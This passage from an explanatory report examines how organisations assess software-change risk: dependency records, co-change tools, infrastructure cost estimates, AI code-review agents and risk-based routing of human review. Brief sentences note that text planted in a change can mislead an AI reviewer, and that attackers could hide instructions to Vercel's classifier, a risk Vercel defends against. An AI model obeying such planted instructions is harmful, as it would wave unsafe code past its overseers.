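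*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) has a similar example, in which a service chooses which other service to call based on the request type, and nobody had registered the dependency. Investigators find it in recorded traffic only after an alert, but an approver needs to know about it before the release.

Stale records are the main weakness of impact assessment because the approver has no way to notice when the database is missing a link. An outdated link is less serious, since the approver only wastes a few minutes on an irrelevant service.

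Records go out of date because the systems they describe keep changing. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) analysed traffic at Alibaba and found that each dependency graph had, on average, more than 45 different call patterns, in proportions that shifted over time. ServiceNow's *CMDB Health KPIs and metrics* counts a record as stale if nobody has updated it for a set period, 60 days by default. This test can catch neglected records, but it would pass the payment service's record if someone had updated it yesterday without adding the renewal link.

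It's hard to say how common missing links are, because few organisations publish checks of their records. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) provides some independent evidence. Only one of the 21 system records the auditors examined met all the department's requirements, though many of the faults were minor. The department's quarterly checks leave out more than 60 per cent of its systems. When the department ordered a full check in 2023, after a ransomware attack, ten of its components turned out to have systems they had never recorded. The audit did not test the links between systems, which are probably harder to keep accurate.

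One practitioner interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) said that their organisation's database was at best a list of servers, possibly out of date, that did not record how the servers depended on each other. In a YouGov survey reported in BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost* (2024), 56 per cent of companies rated their own databases 85 per cent accurate or less. Oomnitza, which sells software for managing such records, commissioned the survey. Other documentation also goes out of date, and an outdated wiki contributed to an incident at Amazon.

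### Files that change together

The history of a codebase can reveal links between files that nobody wrote down. If engineers have nearly always edited two files together, someone who edits only one may have forgotten the other. Microsoft built a tool called Rex on this idea (Mehta, Bhagwan and colleagues, 2020).

1. Rex reads several months of commits and finds sets of files that engineers often changed together.
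2. It compares the edits within each set to learn which kinds of edit go together. For example, a new name in one file may usually come with the same new name in another.
3. When a pull request changes only some of the files in a set, Rex posts a comment that suggests the others and links to the past commits behind the suggestion.

In one case, an engineer renamed a service but did not update the file that assigns firewall rules to services. The rules would have stopped applying to the renamed service, and no compiler would have caught the mistake.

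Rex ran for 14 months on 360 of Microsoft's repositories (collections of code or configuration), and engineers acted on 4,926 of its suggestions. In seven repositories that the researchers studied closely, its precision was between 66 and 82 per cent on past commits but only between 7 and 19 per cent in live use. They explain the gap with an example in which Rex predicts 100 linked edits and is right about 90 of them. Engineers remember to make 88 of those 90 edits without help, so Rex comments only on the two they forgot and on the ten where it is wrong. Its precision is 90 per cent on past commits but 17 per cent in live use (2 ÷ 12). Any tool that warns people about what they have missed will have this problem, so a good result on past commits may be a poor guide to how many useless comments engineers will see.

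The low precision may be acceptable if some of the suggestions catch important mistakes. Mehta and colleagues emailed 65 engineers who had accepted a suggestion. Of the 16 who replied, seven thought that without the suggestion they might have introduced a bug, broken the build or disrupted the service. Of 156 engineers who replied about a suggestion they had not acted on, 99 still found it relevant or useful to think about. These are the engineers' own opinions, and Microsoft did not measure whether Rex reduced incidents.

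If engineers at the payment company had usually edited the retry settings along with the timeout, a tool like Rex would suggest checking them. However, Rex learns from each repository separately, so it would not connect the timeout to the renewal service if the two teams kept their code in different repositories.

### What language models add

Sometimes neither the code nor its history contains the link between a change and what it affects. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) collects several such cases. In March 2023 an automatic security update to an operating-system image deleted network routes at Datadog, a monitoring company, and took offline roughly 50 to 60 per cent of its nodes (the machines that run its services). None of the applications' code mentioned the image. In November 2022 the subscription company RevenueCat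 upgraded its database, and most of its backend systems failed under live traffic. The company had rehearsed the upgrade by checking data consistency and read speed, but had not replayed writes. Seedat also notes that if an engineer renames a metric that an alert refers to by name, the alert finds no data and never fires, and no error appears.

Seedat proposes to combine the links in a dependency graph with similarities in wording:

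impact = λs + (1 − λ)p

The score s measures how similar an item's text is to that of the changed item. The score p spreads along the links from the changed item and fades with each step. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two scores. One of Seedat's examples is a requirement that payments must time out. The function that completes an order doesn't mention timeouts, so a search by wording would miss it, but links connect it to the requirement through the setting and the payment function. Other affected items can be found only through their wording. The method was illustrated in a trial on a toy system of 13 items, which is too small to establish its accuracy. Links alone had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.93, while combining the two scores found every affected item but with a precision of only 0.45.

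A language model can look beyond similar wording and infer why one edit would make another necessary. Stengg and colleagues gave a model the bug report, the original fix and a list of code directly linked to it. In their best version, three prompts have the model gather evidence for and against each item, then remove items and add missing ones, and finally put the answer into a standard format. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised precision from 15.8 to 32.9 per cent and recall from 23.5 to 33.8 per cent, which means the tool still missed about two-thirds of the consequences. It typically took about 11 seconds per commit.

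The list of links seems to matter. In an earlier study by the same group, *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), GPT-5 worked from simple prompts without such a list. Its median F1 score was zero, so for at least half of the commits it did not correctly name any affected code.

Both studies probably understate what is now possible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small, cheap model and could not search the codebase. A stronger model that can open files and follow references would have much more information. Depending on the model, an approver who reruns the analysis may also get a different list. When the researchers ran a simpler, single-prompt version of their tool three times, Gemini gave identical lists for 262 of the 263 commits, but Qwen3 Coder Plus did so for only 110 and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57.

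Language models have done much better on written requirements. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o found 85.7 per cent of the requirements that a change affected, and a person had to inspect only 3.0 per cent of all requirements. Given background knowledge about the field, it found 95.8 per cent, and the share to inspect rose to 3.4 per cent. Requirements describe in plain language what a system should do, so the model didn't have to trace connections through code.

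### Previewing an infrastructure change

Infrastructure changes are easier to assess in one way, because software can list many of their direct effects before they happen. Many teams describe their servers, databases and networks in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, then creates or alters the equipment to match. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes a preview in which Terraform checks the current state of the equipment it manages, compares it with the files, and lists what it would create, change or delete. A reviewer who expected a small edit and finds a database marked for deletion can stop the change before it is made.

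The preview can be wrong in several ways. Someone else may change the system between the preview and the release, so HashiCorp advises checking a fresh plan before applying it. Some plans include updates that never happen. A plan may also look fine but fail when Terraform applies it, for example because it refers to an outdated machine image, as *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) points out. The preview may also omit resources that someone set up by hand, such as the two virtual machines in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025), which were added outside Terraform and aren't described in its files.

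Even a perfect preview shows only how a change will affect the infrastructure. It can show that a database will restart, but not which customers will be in the middle of a purchase when it does.

### Estimating the infrastructure bill

Since the preview lists what a change will create and remove, software can estimate how much the change will add to the monthly cloud bill. Infracost, a tool that works with Terraform files, prices the infrastructure with and without the pull request's edits and posts the difference on the pull request. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, can show a similar estimate after the plan and before Terraform applies it, along with a list of the items it could not price.

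Fixed charges are simple to estimate. Infracost's *Usage costs* explains that the tool multiplies a server's hourly price by 730 hours, assuming it runs all month. Charges that depend on use are harder to estimate because the files don't show how much data customers will store or send. Teams can supply their own usage figures. Otherwise, Infracost fills in small default amounts, intended to bring each charge to about $5 a month, to remind engineers that the item isn't free.

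Suppose the payment team wants to record every bank's response times before it shortens the timeout. Its pull request adds two servers at $0.20 an hour and a log store that costs $0.50 per gigabyte ingested. These prices are also invented.

| Item | Tool's assumption | Estimate per month | Actual use | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | 730 hours each | $292 | 730 hours each | $292 |
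| Log store | 10 gigabytes | $5 | 4,000 gigabytes | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$297** | | **$2,292** |

The estimate is exact for the servers but omits almost all of the cost of the logs. An engineer who knows the combined size of the banks' responses could enter 4,000 gigabytes, and the tool would then post the correct total.

### Spending rules and named approvers

A spending rule sets a limit above which a change needs someone's attention. Infracost's *Guardrails* describes rules that apply when a pull request raises the monthly cost by more than a set amount or takes the total over budget. These rules can notify chosen people or block the pull request until someone reviews it.

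Suppose the payment company blocks any pull request that adds more than $1,000 a month in costs and emails the team lead. With the default figures, the estimate for the logging change is $297 a month, so the change passes without an email to the lead. With the correct figure, the estimate is $2,292, and the change has to wait for the lead's decision.

The rule has gaps even when the estimate is right. Once the lead has unblocked the pull request, further cost increases in it do not block it again, so the engineer could add ten more servers, for another $1,460 a month, without a second approval. Infracost chose this design to avoid frustrating engineers with repeated blocks. The block also works only if the code-hosting site is set to refuse merges when the cost check fails, and the site's administrators can usually override it.

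Terraform users can write similar rules. A sample policy in HashiCorp's *Cost estimation overview* allows a change to add no more than $100 a month. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three settings for handling a change that breaks a policy. An "advisory" policy only gives a warning. A "soft mandatory" policy blocks the change until a person with the right permission overrides it, which leaves a record of who made the decision. A "hard mandatory" policy blocks the change unless someone removes the policy. The soft mandatory setting comes closest to giving a named person the decision, though only for changes estimated to exceed the limit.

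There is very little research on whether cost estimates change decisions. *Mining for Cost Awareness in the Infrastructure as Code Artifacts* (2023) examined open-source projects that use Terraform and found that developers act to cut costs, and not only by picking cheaper services, but it did not test whether estimates prompted them to. Infracost reports savings to its customers, but it calculates them by subtracting the final cost of a pull request from its highest cost while a rule was active. If an engineer proposes an expensive server by mistake and corrects it an hour later, the whole difference counts as a saving, even if the engineer would have noticed the mistake without the estimate. A company could get a better answer by showing the estimate on a random half of its pull requests and comparing the resulting costs of the two halves.

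### The cost of outages and engineers' time

The infrastructure bill is often the smallest cost of a bad change. Cutting the timeout from ten seconds to three adds nothing to it. But if the shop takes $600,000 an hour and the short timeout makes 5 per cent of purchases fail for two hours, the shop loses up to $60,000 in sales. Six engineers who each spend three hours on the incident, at $100 an hour, add $1,800. *PRAXIS* (2025), a paper on diagnosing cloud failures, cites other sources for an average cost of more than $2 million an hour for production incidents. An average like this is of little use for estimating a particular company's losses, which depend on what stops working and when.

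Cost estimates from tools such as Infracost and Terraform leave out lost sales and engineers' time, so a change that saves money on infrastructure can look better than it is. If an engineer removes a standby database that costs $900 a month, the estimate shows a saving, so a limit on cost increases won't stop the change. If the main database then fails, the company has no spare, and the outage may last hours longer.

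## Language models that read the change and report problems

An engineer who receives a high risk score still has to work out what is wrong with the change, and estimates of its impact and cost don't help. A language model can read the change and report a specific fault. For the change to the payment timeout, it might warn that the service's retries could charge customers twice. The engineer can check this in a few minutes by reading the retry code. A single risk score of 0.8 can't be checked this way, because a company can judge such scores only over many changes.

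### How a review agent works

Early trials often gave the model very little information. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes one in which the model received a single method, a named block of code, and had to criticise it in fewer than 50 words.

In 2026, review agents can choose what to read beyond the change itself. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes the agent behind Copilot code review, which accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. The agent explores the repository to see how the changed code fits in. It also reads linked issues and pull requests, so it can notice code that works but doesn't meet the project's requirements. It plans its review of a long pull request before starting, and it records problems as it reads because earlier versions waited until the end and lost some of their findings.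 According to GitHub's November announcement, *Copilot code review* (2026), the agent can now draw on other repositories. That could help with the payment timeout if the code for subscription renewals is in another team's repository.

Several agents look for faults separately, because two runs of the same model can find different ones. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search in parallel, check each suspected bug to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. Large or complex changes get more agents, and trivial ones get a lighter pass, which saves money. But a one-line edit can look trivial and still be dangerous. In one case at Anthropic, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

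Copilot checks its findings in two ways (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). The cheapest tier, Lite, uses voting, and publishes a comment only if enough of its four reviewers report the same issue. Suppose that each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a certain bug and a 5 per cent chance of raising a certain false alarm, and that they err independently. If one report were enough, Copilot would publish the bug 87 per cent of the time and the false alarm 19 per cent of the time. If it required two reports, it would publish them 52 and 1.4 per cent of the time. Voting therefore removes most false alarms, but it also discards bugs that only one reviewer noticed. It works less well when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

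The more expensive tiers, Balanced and Max, add an AI reviewer that examines the findings and can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, one reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. Another file already handled missing products, so Copilot had reason to drop the warning.

The agent then posts the remaining problems. Anthropic's tool writes one overview comment and attaches others to the lines with bugs. Copilot groups repeated errors into one comment and offers fixes that the author can apply in batches. Anthropic leaves approval to a person, although some organisations let an AI approval count towards merging.

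### How many real faults the agents find

GitHub has published the largest recent set of figures, all about its own product. It tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 reviews at GitHub and its owner, Microsoft.

| Copilot tier | Reviewers | How it filters findings | Estimated share of issues found | Median time | Median cost |
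|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Voting | 57% | 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Additional reviewer | 61% | 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, from three models | Additional reviewer | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Max costs about 40 times as much as Lite and finds ten more of every hundred issues. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested the two on different code. The shares of issues found are also estimates, since nobody has a complete list of the issues in a live pull request.

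GitHub's own benchmark shows how much the list matters. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced the benchmark in October, with representative pull requests and an answer key drawn from several sources. Balanced led the public ranking that month but had found only 26 per cent of the confirmed issues. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online and had queried the ranking's data. GitHub has since redesigned the tier, but the 26 and 61 per cent figures are probably also based on different sets of issues, so the difference between them is probably not all progress.

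Rival companies' tests are even harder to reconcile. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, by DeepSource, a company in the same market, reports that the review tool Greptile found 82 per cent of the bugs in its maker's own benchmark. When a competitor, Augment Code, ran a test on the same five repositories, Greptile found 45 per cent. The original benchmark had only 50 data points, so chance alone could move the 82 per cent by about 11 points in either direction. Most of the 37-point gap must therefore come from how each company set up and scored its test.

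Artificial bugs make the results look even better. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and found an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic pull requests but only 0.066 on real ones. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, missed nearly all of the inefficient database queries. Those two models are no longer among the strongest. A very low score on real code can also mean that the answer key omits faults that human reviewers overlooked.

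These shares matter most to an approver when the agent finds nothing, which happened in 29 per cent of Copilot's reviews before the latest redesign. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pull requests contain one fault each, and that an agent finds 61 per cent of them, with three-quarters of its comments correct. It comments on about 24 pull requests, 18 of them faulty. Of the 76 without comments, 12 still contain a fault, or about 16 per cent. A review without comments is useful because it roughly halves the chance of a fault from the original 30 per cent, but it falls far short of ruling one out.

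### Wrong and trivial comments

The three-quarters in that example is GitHub's figure for Balanced, the most precise tier, so about one comment in four didn't point to a real issue. With just over one comment per review, that is a small burden for a single pull request, but a team that merges 1,000 pull requests a month would have to read and dismiss roughly 250 to 300 such comments.

Anthropic reports a much lower rate, with engineers marking less than 1 per cent of its tool's findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a comment they think is wrong or petty without marking it, so this figure is closer to a complaint rate than an error rate. The company also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent, which shows that the tool comments often but not how many of its comments mattered.

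At Ericsson, expert developers judged the model's reviews of ten pieces of code. They criticised comments that were irrelevant, too long, or wrong about variable types or input parameters. *CR-Bench*, which tested agents built on two leading models, also found that useful comments can be scarce among unhelpful ones.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on correct and faulty programs, along with their requirements, and found that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code. The model may also give a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict, so a human reviewer cannot judge a comment by how well it reads. Text inside a change, such as a claim that the security team has already approved it, can also mislead a model.

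### Comments that developers act on

Companies often measure usefulness by what developers do with the comments. Developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved 73.8 per cent of automated comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports an estimate of about 40 per cent for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that flags violations of the company's written best practices. The higher rate doesn't show that Beko's tool is better, because the two tools comment on different things and "resolved" can mean either a change to the code or just a closed discussion. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each of more than 22,000 comments in 178 GitHub repositories.

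Even a count of real edits doesn't measure failures prevented. Suppose an agent leaves four comments on the timeout change. The engineer addresses three by renaming a variable, correcting a spelling mistake and adding a missing unit test. The fourth is about double charges, and the engineer responds by raising the timeout from three seconds to four. The team can report that it acted on every comment, but customers whose banks take five seconds will still pay twice. Other comments lead engineers to properly fix faults that the automated tests would have caught anyway, or that would never have interrupted the service.

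An agent could catch the inadequate repair if it checked the new version against its earlier comment. But most benchmarks test only a single review pass. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tries to fill this gap with 2,269 real review tasks that span several rounds, where a fault can persist or change as the author revises the code.

To measure how many failures the agent prevents, a company could switch it on for a random half of its changes and compare the production incidents in the two halves. Incidents are rare, so this takes many changes. At Meta's base rate of 0.17 per cent, a company would need about 130,000 changes in each half for a good chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in incidents. Meta could do that in about five months. A company that makes 10,000 changes a year would need 26 years, so it will have to rely on indirect measures or on larger companies' results.

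### When similar models write and review the code

Language models increasingly write the code under review as well. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 per cent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can automatically review pull requests from GitHub's own coding agent.

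*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this weakens the check, because models from one family share their architecture and training data and so are likely to share blind spots. The chance that a fault gets past both of them is

P(both miss) = P(author misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the author missed)

Suppose the author overlooks ten faults and the reviewer normally misses 40 per cent. Four faults remain if their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten remain if the reviewer misses everything the author misses. An agent that finds 60 per cent of faults in code by many different authors may therefore find far fewer in code that its own model wrote. In the payment timeout example, a coding agent might write code that works only if every bank answers within a second, and a reviewer built on the same model might not flag it.

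Different models often make the same mistakes, at least on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match only a third of the time.

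In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52 per cent when the same model did both reviews and 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Starting Claude's review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, made no significant difference. Song's records for the Claude reviews are incomplete, and the planted errors may differ from those Claude makes itself.

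In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested code review on mistakes that models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and submitted final versions, which the researchers checked with hidden tests.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
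|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two-thirds of its own failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's failures, but it was also the stronger programmer. GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude on Claude's ten failures, though ten is too few for a firm conclusion. It also broke 13 programs that had worked. The reviewers had to submit a finished program, which probably encouraged rewriting. An agent that only comments can't break working code unless someone accepts a bad suggestion.

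GitHub tested newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the 219 pull requests in ReviewBench. With a budget of $3 per review, the two together caught 66.2 per cent of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3 per cent. Mixing models therefore seems to help, but only by about five percentage points. The gain could be larger when one of the models also wrote the code, because the test measured the overlap between two reviewers, not between an author and a reviewer.

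*The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends giving the reviewer something outside the code to check it against, since otherwise it can only compare the code with itself. The limited evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, reviewers from the two weaker models did slightly better without the original request, and GPT-5.4 did about the same either way. A request may not help much if it contains the same wrong assumption as the code. If an engineer asks for a three-second timeout "because banks answer within a second", and that is wrong, the request misleads both the author and the reviewer. A record of how long the banks took last December would expose the mistake, but a second model without that record would probably miss it, even if a different company had trained it.

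## Using risk scores to decide which changes a person must review

Few organisations have the time for a person to review every change carefully. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), and developers lose more time waiting for their own changes to be reviewed. An organisation can use a risk score and an impact assessment to choose which changes a person should read.

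### When a review is worth its cost

A human review is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability that the change fails, L is the loss if it fails, d is the chance that a review prevents the failure, and c is the cost of the review, including the delay.

Suppose a failure would cost $40,000 and a review prevents 30 per cent of failures. The review costs $100, made up of $50 for half an hour of an engineer's time and $50 for the delay. If a change has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, the expected saving is $60 (0.005 × $40,000 × 0.3), so the review costs more than it saves. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected saving is $600, and the review is well worth its cost. The break-even probability is c ÷ (L × d), where c is the cost of the review, L is the cost of a failure and d is the share of failures that a review prevents. In this example, it is about 0.83 per cent.

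The size of the loss matters as much as the probability of failure. Say a risk model gives a change to the payment timeout a 0.2 per cent chance of failing, and the company expects to lose $60,000 in sales if it does. A review would save $36 on average, so the change goes live without one. But if the shorter timeout also breaks subscription renewals, a link nobody recorded in the database, the loss might be $1 million and the saving $600. A missing link can therefore let a dangerous change skip review even when the risk score is right.

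To use the rule, a company needs the probability that a change will cause an incident, but many risk scores only rank changes. It can estimate that probability roughly by counting how many past changes in each score band caused incidents. In Meta's 2023 test data, about 0.88 per cent of the riskiest twentieth of diffs caused a serious incident, compared with 0.04 per cent of the safest half. If a serious incident loses the company $40,000, reviewing the riskiest twentieth would barely pay for itself, while at a loss of $1 million, even reviewing the safest half would be worth the expense.

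Researchers often choose a threshold without considering these costs. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues say that missing a risky change is worse than flagging a safe one, but they chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which ignores money. About 12 of every 13 changes their model flags are risky. With the costs in the example, a review would pay for itself even if only one flagged change in 120 were risky. About 1.1 per cent of the changes the model doesn't flag cause incidents, which is still above that break-even point. A lower threshold would raise many more false alarms but probably save money. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, recommends that future studies give missed faults more weight than false alarms and set that weight in advance.

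### The chance that a review prevents a failure

Companies can estimate p from their records and L from past outages, but they rarely know d. The next table keeps the loss at $40,000 and the cost at $100 and varies only d.

| Share of failures that review prevents (d) | Saving if p = 0.5% | Saving if p = 5% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $100 | 5% |
| 10% | $20 | $200 | 2.5% |
| 30% | $60 | $600 | 0.83% |
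| 60% | $120 | $1,200 | 0.42% |

Even with an accurate risk model, a company that knows only that d is between 5 and 60 per cent can't tell whether to review changes with a 0.5 per cent chance of failing or to stop reviewing those with a 4 per cent chance.

Not knowing d also distorts estimates of p. A risk model learns mostly from changes that people have reviewed, so it estimates the chance that a change fails despite review. If reviewed changes of some type fail 0.5 per cent of the time and review prevents 30 per cent of failures, the same changes would fail about 0.7 per cent of the time without review (0.5 ÷ 0.7), and each review saves $86. If review prevents 60 per cent, they would fail 1.25 per cent of the time without it, and each review saves $300. Effective review therefore makes changes look safer, which makes it more tempting to stop reviewing them.

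The value of d also varies from change to change. A reviewer can spot a missing check by reading the code, but can't tell from the number "3" how long banks take to respond in December. At Vercel, a web-hosting company, an AI classifier marked a change to redirects as high-risk. A person reviewed and approved the change, and it caused an incident.

If a machine has already reviewed the change, d covers only the failures that the machine missed and a person would catch. *The End of Code Review* argues that this group is shrinking while the cost of human review stays the same, so human review is no longer worthwhile. That conclusion depends on a value of d that nobody has measured well. The argument also treats machine reviews as deterministic, although two runs of the same model can find different faults. *More Effort or a Different Model?* tested Claude models on 55 patches that looked plausible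 but were wrong, and no setting reliably blocked them, though people might miss the same patches.

### Path rules, thresholds and tickets

The simplest routing rule uses file location. A team lists the folders that hold its login, payment or security code, and any change to them needs approval from a named owner. The rule is easy to explain and audit, and it would catch the payment timeout edit, however harmless it looked. But it also requires approval for a corrected comment in the payment folder, while letting a major rewrite elsewhere through without it.

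Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a system in which a language model, Google's Gemini, reads each pull request and labels it high-risk or low-risk. High-risk categories include authentication, payments and infrastructure, while low-risk ones include styling, documentation and tests. The model must quote evidence from the code before it gives the label, so that the label doesn't rest on the title alone. The system automatically approves low-risk pull requests. Regardless of the label, fixed rules require a person to review any pull request that changes at least 100 files or touches a protected path.

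Vercel needs the fixed rules because the model wrongly labels 8 per cent of security changes and 7 per cent of changes affecting data integrity as low-risk. An attacker could also hide instructions to the model in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters, which can carry such instructions, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a person reviews the pull request.

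A numerical score offers more control than two labels, because the company can move the threshold. But a language model that knows the costs may report a different risk. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI reviewers to judge 720 patches, half of which failed their tests. Each reviewer gave a probability of failure and a decision. The right decision is to reject a patch when

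p ≥ cost of rejecting a good patch ÷ (cost of accepting a bad patch + cost of rejecting a good patch)

If accepting a bad patch costs as much as rejecting a good one, the threshold is a 50 per cent probability that the patch is bad. If accepting a bad patch costs ten times as much, the threshold is 9.1 per cent. The costs shouldn't affect the probability itself, because the patch is the same. But when the prompt gave the 10-to-1 costs and the matching threshold, the AI reviewers' stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, some up and some down. Most of that was ordinary variation, since the probabilities also moved when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The extra movement was about 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four reviewers it could have been chance.

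Decisions made under the 10-to-1 prompt were still poor, with 1.4 to 3.7 times the loss of rejecting every patch. Kudum and colleagues then used ordinary code to apply the 9.1 per cent threshold to the probabilities the reviewers had given when both kinds of error were weighted equally. This reduced the loss to between 1.0 and 1.1 times that of rejecting every patch. A company should therefore have the model estimate the risk without telling it how errors are weighted, and apply the threshold separately. Even then, this method accepted at most 2.25 per cent of patches and did no better than rejecting them all. Far fewer than half of real changes fail, so more would pass in practice.

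An organisation can put the rules into the approval policy for the change tickets that its pipeline opens automatically. The payment company's policy might first send every change that affects a protected path to that code's owner, then send any remaining change above the break-even probability to a reviewer, and approve the rest if all tests passed. If the policy checked the score first, it could approve the timeout change because of a low score before applying the path rule.

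The threshold for review can also depend on the day of the week. If an outage lasts three times as long at weekends because few engineers are at work, the loss in the example rises to $120,000 and the break-even probability falls from 0.83 to 0.28 per cent. More changes are then worth reviewing, or they can wait until Monday.

### How Meta replaced blanket code freezes

Meta used to block almost all code changes during its most sensitive periods, such as major holidays. Engineers objected that the freeze also stopped harmless work, such as changes to internal tools. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company moved to more selective methods.

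An expert in each area first listed the riskiest paths. Diffs to some of these paths could not land in the codebase. For others, the author had to give a reason and sometimes get the expert's approval. When the researchers tested the lists on past diffs, the lists held back 27.3 per cent of all diffs but caught only 38 per cent of those that caused serious incidents. Choosing diffs at random would have caught about 27 per cent, so the experts' judgement had some value. A statistical model that rated files caught 56 per cent while holding back the same number of diffs, and a model that rated whole diffs caught 60.8 per cent.

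The models also let Meta choose what share of diffs to hold back. For each freeze, engineers and managers compare the share of diffs that a threshold would delay with the share of incidents it would catch, and agree on how many diffs to delay. They then run the model on three to six months of diffs to find the score that would delay that share, which ranges from 5 per cent at weekends to 50 per cent at the most sensitive times. Meta doesn't need to know d to use this method, but managers still have to decide how many delayed diffs one avoided incident is worth.

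Abreu and colleagues explain that an engineer whose diff scores too high can wait for the freeze to end, rework the diff to lower its score, or ask managers for an exception. Reworking may make the diff safer, for example if the engineer removes an unnecessary edit to a critical file. But an engineer could also split the diff into several smaller ones with lower scores and release them all without reducing the total risk.

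The first major test was a three-day period in July 2023, when Meta had record traffic.

| What happened to the diffs | Share of all diffs |
|---|---|
| Landed without interruption | 74% |
| Held back at first | 26% |
| – then landed for a reason that Meta had approved in advance | 8.8% |
| – then landed after managers approved an exception | 0.28% |
| – waited until the period ended | about 17% |

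Meta had no major incidents in those three days. About a third of the diffs it held back landed because the author selected a standard reason, so a second person wasn't necessarily involved when a diff had a high score.

Over the winter holidays, Meta held back 16 per cent of diffs. Mockus and colleagues report that 42 per cent more diffs landed than in the previous winter and that serious incidents fell by 52 per cent, so incidents per diff fell by about two-thirds. The comparison is between different years, so better tests, different projects or luck may account for some of the fall. The previous winter also had restrictions, so the result doesn't show what would have happened under a complete freeze.

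Meta says the risk score had helped it eliminate major code freezes by 2025. During one big event with a partner in 2024, the company landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, "with minimal production impact", but it didn't say how many incidents they caused. At the 2023 rate for the safest half of changes, 10,000 changes would cause about four serious incidents, and at the average rate about 17. A complete freeze would have prevented all of these, at least until it ended, so the benefit depends on how much harm delaying the 10,000 changes would have done.

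### How RADAR chooses diffs that need no reviewer

Lifting a freeze lets a diff land sooner, but a colleague has normally still reviewed it. Meta has since used the score to remove that review for some diffs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

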